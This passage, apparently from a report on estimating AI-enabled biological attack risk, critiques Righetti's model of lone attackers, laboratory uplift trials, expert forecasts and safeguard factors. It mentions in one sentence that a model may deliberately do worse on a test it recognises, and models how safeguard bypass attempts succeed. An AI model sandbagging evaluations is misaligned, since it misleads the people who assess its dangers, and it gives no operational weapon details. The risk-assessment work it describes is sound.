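Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model and a fifth of those who would succeed if they tried, but they account for about three-quarters of the attacks. That share depends almost entirely on the assumption that they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try. If PhDs tried at the graduates' rate, they would account for only 24% of attacks, and the chance of an epidemic would fall to 0.05% a year. The baseline is just as sensitive to the general level of radicalization. Dividing every group's rate by thirty, in line with the appendix, would reduce the chance of an epidemic to 0.005% a year, or one epidemic every 20,000 years.

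Righetti ran 100,000 Monte Carlo draws instead of multiplying central values. The results are close to the hand calculation, except for deaths:

| Result | By hand | Simulated | Simulated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would succeed | 97,500 | 89,000 | 23,000–405,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.02–1.4% |
| Deaths per year | 3,800 | 2,000 | 146–35,000 |

The figure of 89,000 is the number of people who would succeed if everyone in the model tried and persisted for as long as a typical attacker, not the number who already have the necessary skills. If every science graduate kept trying for a year, the survey's 7% success rate would apply to all of them, and that group's contribution would be seven times as large.

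The two figures for deaths differ mainly because the hand calculation uses 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which is close to a mean, while the simulated figure of 2,000 deaths a year is a median. If deaths per epidemic follow a log-normal distribution, their median is only about 1 million, and using that in the hand calculation gives 1,500 deaths a year. Righetti calls the simulated figure expected deaths, but that term means the mean, which would be higher.

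The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, twice Righetti's figure. The survey's higher death threshold makes little difference, since the model expects 95% of its epidemics to exceed it. But the two figures are only partly comparable, because the survey covered every human cause and the model covers only lone attackers. Righetti suggests that laboratory accidents may account for part of the gap, and attacks by states and larger groups would add to it. If both estimates were right, lone attackers would account for about half of all the risk from human-caused epidemics, which is hard to reconcile with Montague's view that only well-funded groups could succeed. The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti reports not having known the survey's median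 when making the estimate, but answers from the same survey had already helped to set the model's laboratory success rate.

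## GovAI's model with AI assistance added

To add AI to this baseline, Righetti supposes that future AI systems reach certain test results, which the model calls "capability thresholds". Righetti then changes the model's inputs to match and compares the new estimate with the old one. The estimates leave out any new safeguards because they are meant to help companies and governments judge what such safeguards would be worth.

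| Threshold | Test result that would show it | Inputs that Righetti changes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory coaching | With AI, 10 percentage points more science graduates make the model's standard virus within three months | Laboratory success for all three groups; radicalization rate for science graduates and others |
| Operational planning | With AI, science graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average | None |
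| Virus discovery | Experts produce a design that most judges on a panel think likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19 | Escalation; deaths per epidemic |

In Righetti's coaching scenario, AI systems cross the laboratory and planning thresholds. In the discovery scenario, they cross all three.

The laboratory trial would involve 100 science graduates, all with internet access. One group would also have the best AI systems available, without safeguards, while the other would have only systems about as good as those of 2023. The threshold therefore measures AI progress since 2023, not the effect of AI as a whole. If the two groups were equal in size, a result at the threshold might be five successes against none, which just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Righetti sensibly also requires that a second team be able to repeat the finding. The closest real trial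 so far, in 2025, found no significant benefit from AI.

The coaching scenario is almost entirely about AI's effect on laboratory work, and crossing the planning threshold changes no input. The average chance of operational success should fall once AI coaching lets less able people through the laboratory stage, but Righetti assumes that help with planning roughly offsets this, so the rate stays at 26%. That rate includes very little extra for ability, so there is little to offset. If it fell to the 20% estimated for novices in general, the chance of an epidemic in the coaching scenario would be 0.9% a year instead of 1.1%.

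### The coaching scenario by hand

The table repeats the earlier calculation with the new inputs. Each cell gives the baseline value, then the value with AI.

| Group | Laboratory success | People who would succeed | Radicalization rate, per million per year | Yearly chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20% → 40% | 19,500 → 39,000 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.59% → 1.2% |
| Science graduates | 1% → 11% | 52,000 → 572,000 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.16% → 3.4% |
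| Others | 0.05% → 1% | 26,000 → 520,000 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.03% → 1.0% |
| All | – | 97,500 → 1,131,000 | – | 0.77% → 5.6% |

With a 20% chance of escalation, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.13%, or about one every 90 years. Righetti's simulation gives similar results. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the chance of an epidemic is 1.05%, with a 90% interval of 0.15% to 12.75%.

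With AI assistance, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold. This is because biology PhDs account for three-quarters of the attacks in the baseline, and the number of them who would succeed only doubles. Nearly all the newly capable people are science graduates or others. Even after Righetti doubles the radicalization rates of these two groups, science graduates are a fifth as likely as PhDs to attempt an attack, and others are a fifteenth as likely.

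The trial would test only science graduates, so the new figures for PhDs and others are Righetti's judgement. Righetti argues that AI able to coach graduates would probably help PhDs too, but not as much. Righetti doesn't explain the twentyfold rise in the success of the third group, which accounts for 18% of the attacks in this scenario.

Righetti also applies the trial's 10-point gain to every attacker, including the two-thirds who, according to the perseverance curve, give up within three months. If only those who last three months gained 10 points, graduates' overall success would rise by about 3 points, and the chance of an epidemic would be 0.70% instead of 1.13%. For the average to rise by 10 points, those who last three months would have to gain about 31 points. AI might help them that much, or let some people succeed sooner, but a trial result at the threshold would not show either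 effect.

### Separating capability from motivation

Righetti changes capability and motivation together. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Case | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% | – |
| Only radicalization rates rise | 0.19% | 0.04 |
| Only laboratory success rises | 0.68% | 0.53 |
| Both rise | 1.13% | 0.98 |

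Better laboratory success alone accounts for slightly more than half of the increase, and the rest depends on the doubled radicalization rates. Doubling those rates alone adds very little, because few of the extra people who try would succeed. Changing both adds another 0.41 points, from people who are newly willing to try and also newly able to succeed.

Righetti justifies the doubling by arguing that more people may try if they know AI has improved their chances. That is plausible, but no measurement supports a factor of two. The same reasoning could justify a larger increase. In the model, PhDs have ten times the radicalization rate of graduates, partly because they are more likely to succeed, and AI coaching would raise graduates to about half of the PhDs' original success rate. If it also raised graduates to half of the PhDs' radicalization rate, the chance of an epidemic would be 2.2%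 a year.

The second row of the table also covers people who wrongly believe that AI has made an attack easy. More of them try, but they are no more likely to succeed, so the risk hardly changes. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) uses the term "false affordance" for help that a tool only appears to offer.

The recorded cases of terrorists and lone attackers using AI involve conventional violence. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) lists propaganda, help with explosives, a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas, and a February 2026 school shooting in Canada before which the attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT. These cases fit the doubts of Mauroni, who asks why an angry loner would not simply buy a gun. They show that some violent people will ask AI for help, but they are weaker evidence about what such people would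 choose if a biological attack became much easier, since nobody in these cases had that option.

Mauroni also objects that AI might help with the middle steps of making a weapon but not with the first and last steps, which warnings about AI tend to ignore. Righetti includes those steps, mostly under operational success, and assumes AI has no net effect on them. Mauroni's doubts about motivation are harder to answer. If every radicalization rate in the model were thirty times too high, the chance of an epidemic with AI coaching would be about 0.04% a year, still seven times the baseline.

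### Virus discovery and severity

In the discovery scenario, Righetti keeps the number of capable people and their radicalization rates the same as in the coaching scenario, but raises the chance of escalation from 20% to 30% and deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The simulated chance of an epidemic rises from 1.05% to 1.3% a year. Deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic kills more people.

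The small change in frequency is reasonable. The judges would only have to give the new design a better than one-in-three chance of spreading on its own, and Righetti's baseline already includes a 40% chance that some known design would work. If the two chances are independent, adding a new design with a one-in-three chance raises the chance that at least one design works to 60%. If the rest of Righetti's breakdown stays the same, the chance of escalation would rise from 16% to 24%.

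The change in severity is less well supported. The 90% interval for deaths per epidemic now runs from 100,000 to 100 million, although the threshold requires only an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti says COVID-19 killed about 20 million people. One reviewer of the model asked how a virus similar to COVID-19 could kill 2.5 times as many people. Another pointed out that a vaccine might come sooner if scientists knew the virus's design from the start.

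The 52,000 figure is also a median. A log-normal distribution with that interval has a median of about 3 million deaths and a mean of about 29 million, so mean yearly deaths would be far higher unless the simulation cut off the largest outbreaks.

### Converting deaths into dollars

Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, based on figures that US government agencies use for what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. The 12,000 deaths a year added in the coaching scenario come to $105 billion, rounded to $100 billion, and the 50,000 added in the discovery scenario to about $440 billion.

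The result depends heavily on the value assigned to each death and on the use of medians. Righetti accepts that a lower value per death is defensible for a worldwide estimate. At $3 million per death, another figure in the same appendix, the 12,000 deaths would be valued at $36 billion. The 12,000 figure is the difference between two medians, but a cost-benefit comparison should use means. With the mean of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the hand calculation gives about 24,000 added deaths a year, or $213 billion at the original value per death.

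Righetti concludes that both scenarios meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both qualify through deaths, since the $100 billion is a value placed on lives. Righetti estimates economic damage separately, at $0.57 million per death, or about $7 billion a year for the coaching scenario. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people, so even one without AI would meet the definition. Righetti also estimates how likely the harm is, which such a definition does not include.

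### What the reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, Righetti paid six experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) to review the model. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Participants were advised to spend about five hours on the task. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, gave a range for each input and saw what the model calculated from their answers. If they disagreed with the result, they could give a different overall estimate, and they could revise their estimates after seeing the others' answers.

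The next table compares Righetti's results with the experts' median answers.

| Scenario | Capable people: Righetti | Capable people: experts | Yearly chance of an epidemic: Righetti | Yearly chance of an epidemic: experts | Deaths per year: Righetti | Deaths per year: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89,000 | 75,000 | 0.15% | 0.2% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Coaching | 981,000 | 350,000 | 1.05% | 0.6% | 14,000 | 7,000 |
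| Discovery | 981,000 | 350,000 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 52,000 | 68,000 |

Righetti describes the medians as similar to the original estimates, which is fair given that some individual ranges did not even overlap. But the experts expected AI coaching to triple the risk, not multiply it by seven. Their median deaths rose by only 2,000 a year, worth about $18 billion at Righetti's value per death. With the superforecasters included, the rise was 6,000, worth about $53 billion. (The experts' deaths rise by less than their risk because each figure is a separate median, so different people may stand behind each one.)

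Righetti acknowledges that showing reviewers the draft could pull their answers towards its numbers. Their agreement with its baseline is therefore weak evidence for it. Their estimates for AI coaching, which were lower than the draft's, are stronger evidence because any such pull would have raised them.

Some of the reviewers' comments explain the difference. Three reviewers did not raise the radicalization rates, and one of them called doing so too speculative. Another expected the cost of equipment and materials to limit the effect of AI. Five doubted that operational success was a useful factor to estimate.

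Four reviewers suggested that people with technical training are less likely to radicalize, and two argued the opposite. If PhDs attempted attacks only at the graduates' rate, the baseline risk would fall to 0.05% a year, but the risk in the coaching scenario would fall only to about 0.9%. AI would then multiply the risk nearly twentyfold, but the amount it adds would be almost the same as before. The added risk is a better figure to quote than the ratio because it depends much less on the PhDs' rate.

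### Forecasts of overall risk

The 2025 survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* offers a comparison that does not rely on multiplying factors. Respondents estimated the overall chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then supposing that AI had reached a certain capability. They had not seen Righetti's estimates.

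| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make the standard virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Righetti finds the model and survey results similar, putting the survey's closest equivalent to the coaching scenario at about 2%. That is hard to reconcile with the median expert's 1.25% for a much stronger capability. If half of all science graduates could make the virus, with the coaching scenario's other inputs unchanged, Righetti's model would give 3.6% a year from lone attackers only. With the original radicalization rates, it would still give 1.9%. The experts evidently expected other obstacles to matter more than in the model, or fewer of the newly capable people to try.

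The safeguards in the last row include closed model weights, protection against attempts to bypass a chatbot's restrictions, and a legal requirement for sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Together they remove about nine-tenths of the increase. If they did the same in the coaching scenario, AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year instead of one. This estimate is rough, because screening would also reduce the risk from attackers who do not use AI, and the safeguards would be less effective if anyone could download an equally capable model.

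Later events cast doubt on the 1.5% figure. Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who took the conditional forecast literally should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. In a later survey of 77 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found a median estimate of 0.3% on a similar question, and 0.2% among those who answered again after learning that AI had not helped novices in the 2025 trial. The respondents were different people, so this is not a direct test, but it suggests that people find a high test score more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has achieved it.

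Forecasters in the later survey also considered a more worrying trial result, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Given that result, their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%, roughly double. Righetti's model gives almost the same ratio if laboratory success rises fivefold for graduates and others while PhDs' success rate and the radicalization rates stay the same. The match is partly coincidental, because the forecasters were also counting laboratory accidents and attacks by states and groups. If AI does not affect those, the risk from lone attackers would have to more than double to produce the same total.

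### The focus on lone attackers

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) also argue that tests of AI help with viruses cannot replace tests on chemical weapons, explosives or biological agents that do not spread, because the technical steps differ.

Righetti's defence is that epidemics account for most expected deaths. It would take about ten attacks a year, each killing 100 people, for non-contagious biological weapons to cause 1,000 deaths a year. Righetti cites a count of only nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. The main exception is a very large release of a non-contagious agent, which could kill as many people as an epidemic. Righetti thinks this would probably take an organised group, so it falls outside the model.

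Leaving out groups and states probably affects the estimate of total risk more than the estimate of how much risk AI adds. Suppose that organised groups also had a 0.15% yearly chance of causing an epidemic, and AI made them a fifth more likely to succeed. AI would then add 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk from groups, compared with about one point to the risk from lone attackers in the coaching scenario. The comparison would change if AI let skilled groups make something much deadlier than they could before, since one such attack might do more harm than many attacks by individuals.

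This is a reasonable argument for starting with lone attackers when estimating deaths, but it does not address the point about testing. A company could find that its model gives no useful help with viruses and release it, even though the model helps a terrorist group make a chemical weapon.

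## Turning the results of human uplift trials into stage probabilities

Righetti's coaching scenario starts from a trial result that nobody had observed when Righetti built the model. An uplift trial gives AI assistance to one group but not another and compares their performance. Righetti later helped to run such a trial in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of novices with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

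Neither figure can be used directly in a decomposition model, because the people, tasks and conditions in the trials all differ from those of an attack. An analyst has to decide which parts of the results apply to an attack, and that choice can change the estimated effect of AI severalfold.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous requests were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but nobody received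 instructions for the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. Three of them formed the core workflow, and the main outcome was completing all three.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
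| Handling small volumes (preliminary) | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 |

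The result for the main outcome depends on nine people, four with AI and five without. No difference in the table is statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group completed that task, a significant difference. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner.

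Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the group without AI. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, so that each task informed the estimates for the others. The estimated ratio for the core sequence was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% chance that AI helped at all. For a typical single task of this kind, the ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). These estimates draw on more of the data than the nine completions alone, but they assume that AI's effects on the tasks are related. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished.

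### What the trial rules out

The upper end of the interval for the main outcome is 6.9 percentage points, so the result is hard to reconcile with the 10-point gain that Righetti's laboratory threshold requires. For people who attended nearly every session, the upper end is 8.2 points, also below 10.

This conclusion is stronger because the comparison group had no AI. In Righetti's proposed trial, that group would have AI of about 2023 quality, which should, if anything, narrow the gap. However, Righetti's participants would have three months to make the model's standard virus, and with more time than this trial's eight weeks, AI's early advantage might have led to more completions. That weakens the conclusion. The fair reading is that mid-2025 models did not give novices a 10-point gain on these tasks in eight weeks.

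In relative terms the trial rules out much less. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions. Their own calculations assumed 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. With as few completions as they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

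Given these figures, a bare report of "no significant effect" is weak evidence. A trial like this one would find no significant effect about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, and 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds. Someone who initially thought both equally likely should therefore move only to about 60% for no effect and 40% for a doubling. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, and someone who started with equal odds on no effect and a tripling should move to 78% for no effect. The actual counts are slightly more informative than the significance result, since fewer people finished with AI than without it.

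### Ratios and percentage points

In Righetti's baseline, 1% of science graduates succeed in the laboratory. Multiplying this by a typical-task ratio of 1.4 would give 1.4%, while adding 10 percentage points would give 11%. The next table shows the results of Righetti's model under several readings of the trial, using the same hand calculation as before and changing only the graduates' laboratory success.

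| Reading of AI's effect | Graduates' laboratory success | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1% | 0.15% |
| Bayesian estimate for the core sequence: 1.32 times | 1.3% | 0.16% |
| Upper end of that estimate: 2.35 times | 2.4% | 0.20% |
| Upper end of the difference: 6.9 more points | 7.9% | 0.37% |
| Righetti's threshold: 10 more points | 11% | 0.47% |

The third and fourth rows are both pessimistic readings of the same trial, but AI adds about five times as much risk in the fourth. The choice of scale therefore matters a lot when the model's baseline is much lower than the trial's.

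Whether the ratio or the difference carries over better depends on why the trial's baseline success rate differs from the real task's. Suppose the real task has extra obstacles that AI doesn't help with, and only one person in six gets past them. Trial success rates of 6% without AI and 9% with it would become 1% and 1.5%. The ratio would still be 1.5, but the difference would shrink from 3 percentage points to 0.5. The trial supplied a stocked laboratory and simplified some of the work, so obstacles of this kind probably explain much of the gap between the baselines, and the ratio is the better default.

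The ratio of success rates with and without AI is a poor guide for people who have almost no chance without it. If AI supplies exactly the knowledge they lack, their success rate could rise from nearly zero to several per cent, which no ratio measured on people with some chance of success would predict. Multiplying a high probability by such a ratio can also give an impossible result, since doubling a stage probability of 65% gives 130%. Using an odds ratio instead keeps the result below 100%. In the trial, AI multiplied the odds of success by between 1.6 and 1.8 for growing cells, producing the virus and measuring RNA, although the baselines ranged from 7% to 55%. These odds ratios may be similar by chance, given their wide intervals, and the odds ratio for the DNA task was outside this range.

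Analysts also have to match the ratio to the stage. Righetti's laboratory factor covers the whole procedure, so the ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence is the closer match. Applying the typical-task ratio of 1.42 to each of three tasks would give a factor of 2.9, more than twice the Bayesian model's estimate for the sequence.

### Updating a stage probability

Few analysts would discard their earlier estimate because of one small trial. They can combine the two with Bayes' theorem, which for a success rate can require only addition. The analyst expresses the earlier estimate as counts of imaginary participants who succeeded and failed, then adds the counts from the trial.

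The panel's forecasts can serve as the earlier estimate. If the analyst trusts them as much as they would trust a previous trial with 20 people in each group, 12% success without AI counts as 2.4 successes out of 20, and 27% with AI counts as 5.4 out of 20. Adding the real results gives 7.4 out of 96 without AI, or 7.7%, and 9.4 out of 97 with AI, or 9.7%. The expected gain from AI falls from 15 percentage points to two.

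| How the analyst weighs the evidence | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts alone | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Forecasts worth 20 people per group | 7.7% | 9.7% | 2 points |
| Forecasts worth 100 people per group | 9.7% | 17.5% | 8 points |
| Forecasts worth 20, each real participant counted as a quarter | 9.4% | 16.3% | 7 points |

The weights are invented, and the result depends on them. For predicting a repeat of the same trial, a low weight on the forecasts seems right, because forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of social science experiments, according to research cited by Hong and colleagues. The last row is for an analyst who wants to predict something else, such as success under an attacker's conditions, and who thinks the trial is only partly relevant. Giving the trial less weight moves the estimate back towards forecasts that proved too high in the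 trial, so the analyst ought to lower the forecasts as well.

Adding counts also treats the two groups separately. A forecaster who overestimated how well novices would do without AI probably also overestimated how well they would do with it, so a fuller model would use each group's results to update the estimate for the other.

### From paid volunteers to attackers

The trial measured what people can do in about 156 hours, or eight weeks of half-days. On Righetti's perseverance curve, only half of attackers are still working after two months. If the trial's eight weeks count as two months and nobody finishes sooner, a success rate of 6.6% among those who stay becomes 3.3% among all who start. Later successes by those who continue would raise this figure.

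AI could also increase successes by saving time. If it shortened a year's work to nine months, the share of attackers still trying at the end would rise from a twelfth to a ninth, and successes would rise by a third even if AI made nobody more skilful. In an eight-week trial, this effect would appear only as faster progress, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues saw.

Attackers differ from the volunteers in ways that are harder to correct for. The volunteers who took a non-verbal reasoning test scored about 115 on average, compared with a typical score of 100 in the population, and those with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells. In this respect, the trial overstates what an average person could do. But someone who has found the money and materials for a laboratory may also be unusually able or determined.

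The volunteers also had little expertise, while biology PhDs account for three-quarters of the attacks in Righetti's baseline. If AI multiplied the PhDs' laboratory success by the same 1.32, it would add about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, nearly four times what it adds through graduates. Nobody knows whether AI would help PhDs that much. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that, in company tests, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Sonnet 5 model gave limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up people with expertise.

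The trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Righetti's model puts those obstacles under operational success, so an analyst who lowers the laboratory figure to account for them must leave them out of the operational figure to avoid counting them twice.

The hardest adjustment is for the age of the models tested. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. The 6.9-point limit applies to the models that participants used, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

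Even the same models might have helped people more practised at using them. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A reasonable analyst would therefore keep the trial's estimate as a starting point for newer models but raise the upper end of the range. How far to raise it is a matter of judgement, because a single trial cannot show how the effect changes from one generation of models to the next.

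### Trials that score plans and answers

Most uplift trials test what people can write down. The first attempt, a classroom exercise in 2023, had no comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviews the trials that followed. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at RAND, asked 45 people to plan biological attacks. All of them could use the internet, and some also had an AI model. Judges' ratings of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI's 2024 trial, which supplied the scores in Walsh's simulation, also found no significant difference. Half of its participants were biology PhDs and half were undergraduates.

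Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. In one, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a list of key steps (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

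In separate trials on written laboratory protocols, the ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, which is just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that these figures come from small samples and are reported without uncertainty intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model may also deliberately do worse on a test it recognises.

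| Trial | Participants | What the researchers measured | Result with AI | Stage it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people in 15 teams | Ratings of attack plans | No significant difference (p = 0.64) | Planning |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 people | Scores for written answers | No significant difference | Planning, and knowledge needed at later stages |
| Anthropic, acquisition | Groups of 8–10 | Scores for acquisition plans | 2.53 and 1.70 times | Planning how to acquire materials |
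| Anthropic, protocols | Small samples | Scores for written protocols | 1.82 and 1.97 times | Knowledge needed in the laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 times (2.63–6.87) | Knowledge needed in the laboratory |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completed laboratory work | 0.79 times (0.24–2.62) | Laboratory success |

The last two rows use models from roughly the same period, and the contrast between them is a good reason not to assume that better answers mean better laboratory work. Few other studies have tested people in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study with OpenAI's o1 model, but the study was too small to give a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues describe the other hands-on studies, including one by the UK AI Security Institute,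 as small, short or both.

A score for a plan cannot serve as a stage probability because it includes credit for partial success. Suppose a protocol has ten essential steps, each worth one point. If people get half the steps right without AI and nine-tenths right with it, the score rises by a factor of 1.8. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right rises about 350-fold, from 0.5^10, or 0.1%, to 0.9^10, or 35%. But the score would rise by the same factor if AI users always got the same one step wrong, and their chance of success would then be zero.

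The ratio of two scores also has no fixed meaning. If the marker added ten easy points that everyone earned, scores of 5 and 9 would become 15 and 19, and the ratio would fall from 1.8 to 1.3 with no change in anyone's ability.

Researchers could get closer to a probability by counting the plans with no fatal error. Anthropic did something like this in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, and found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. But even a flawless plan is evidence about only the planning stage, and an overall rating such as RAND's combines several stages without showing which ones AI made easier. Transformer quotes Anthropic as saying it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

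### Safeguards as a factor

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models without the usual filters, so the result measures the effect of AI help without those safeguards. An analyst who wants to estimate the risk from a released model has to account for its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a developer could do this. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort that takes, then uses a risk model to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

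A model can represent the effort of getting past safeguards as added time. If an attacker with AI help needs six months, Righetti's perseverance curve implies that a sixth of attackers will persist long enough. Safeguards that add two months reduce this share to an eighth, which prevents a quarter of the successes. A two-week delay would prevent only about 8%.

It can also enter as failed attempts to get help. If each attempt works 10% of the time and the attacker gives up after five, the chance of ever getting help is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The stage probability is then a weighted average of success with and without AI:

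**Stage probability = s × (success with AI) + (1 − s) × (success without AI)**

Here, s is the share of attackers who get the help. With s at 41% and Righetti's figures of 11% and 1%, the stage probability is 5.1%, so the safeguards remove 59% of the increase. The calculation assumes attempts are independent. In practice, an attacker who finds a way through can use it again, and may get no second try if the company closes their account.

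Anterola and colleagues use a similar factor, which multiplies the harm that AI adds. They set it at 1 for ordinary public access, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for models that anyone can download and modify. They chose these values by judgement and apply them only to cybercrime. The factor is most useful when one model comes in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards, so one trial without safeguards could supply the success rate for both, and only s would differ. The value of s must also account for attackers who switch to another company's model, as in the earlier route-switching example.

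### The case for testing the whole chain

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, argues that none of the planning trials can show whether AI makes an attack more likely, because information is only an early requirement for one. It recommends studying the whole chain.

Hong and colleagues' results support this argument more strongly than the review could. In the internet group, multiplying the separate success rates for the three core tasks gives 55% × 18% × 12%, or 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. In the AI group, the product is 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three. An analyst who multiplied the separate rates would have underestimated the internet group's success more than fivefold. They would also have concluded that AI raised success by about 60%, although fewer people completed all three tasks with AI than without it.

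The product is wrong because the same people tended to pass several tasks, and because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Of the nine people in the internet group who produced the virus, five (56%) also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. Multiplying the rates among people who had passed the earlier tasks, 55% × 21% × 56%, gives the correct 6.6%. Researchers can measure those rates only if the same people attempt all the stages.

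Still, nobody can ethically run a trial of the complete chain, so waiting for one would mean never making an estimate. Researchers can test longer parts of the chain with harmless materials, as Hong and colleagues did, and ask experts about the rest. The lack of whole-chain evidence also does not show that AI's effect is small. Peppin and colleagues conclude from the early trials that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk, but trials that small could easily have missed a doubling. They make a stronger case against treating a planning score as a measure of risk than for concluding that the risk is low.

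## Stage probabilities from AI test scores: SaferAI, CeSIA and MOCET

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and developers have often released stronger models by the time the results come out. A benchmark is cheaper. It is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system attempts without a human participant, so a developer can rerun it on every new model. But the score only measures how many tasks the AI solved, while a decomposition model needs the probability that an attacker using that AI passes a given stage.

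The research organisation SaferAI asks experts to supply this missing link. Anterola and colleagues, some of whom work at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tried to apply SaferAI's method to biology and concluded that they could not yet produce a number. A third method, MOCET, automatically scores the instructions an AI system writes. It reports results to two decimal places, but the evidence behind them is much weaker than that precision suggests.

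### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues describe the method in general terms:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Cybersecurity offers about 560 combinations, which SaferAI cut to nine.
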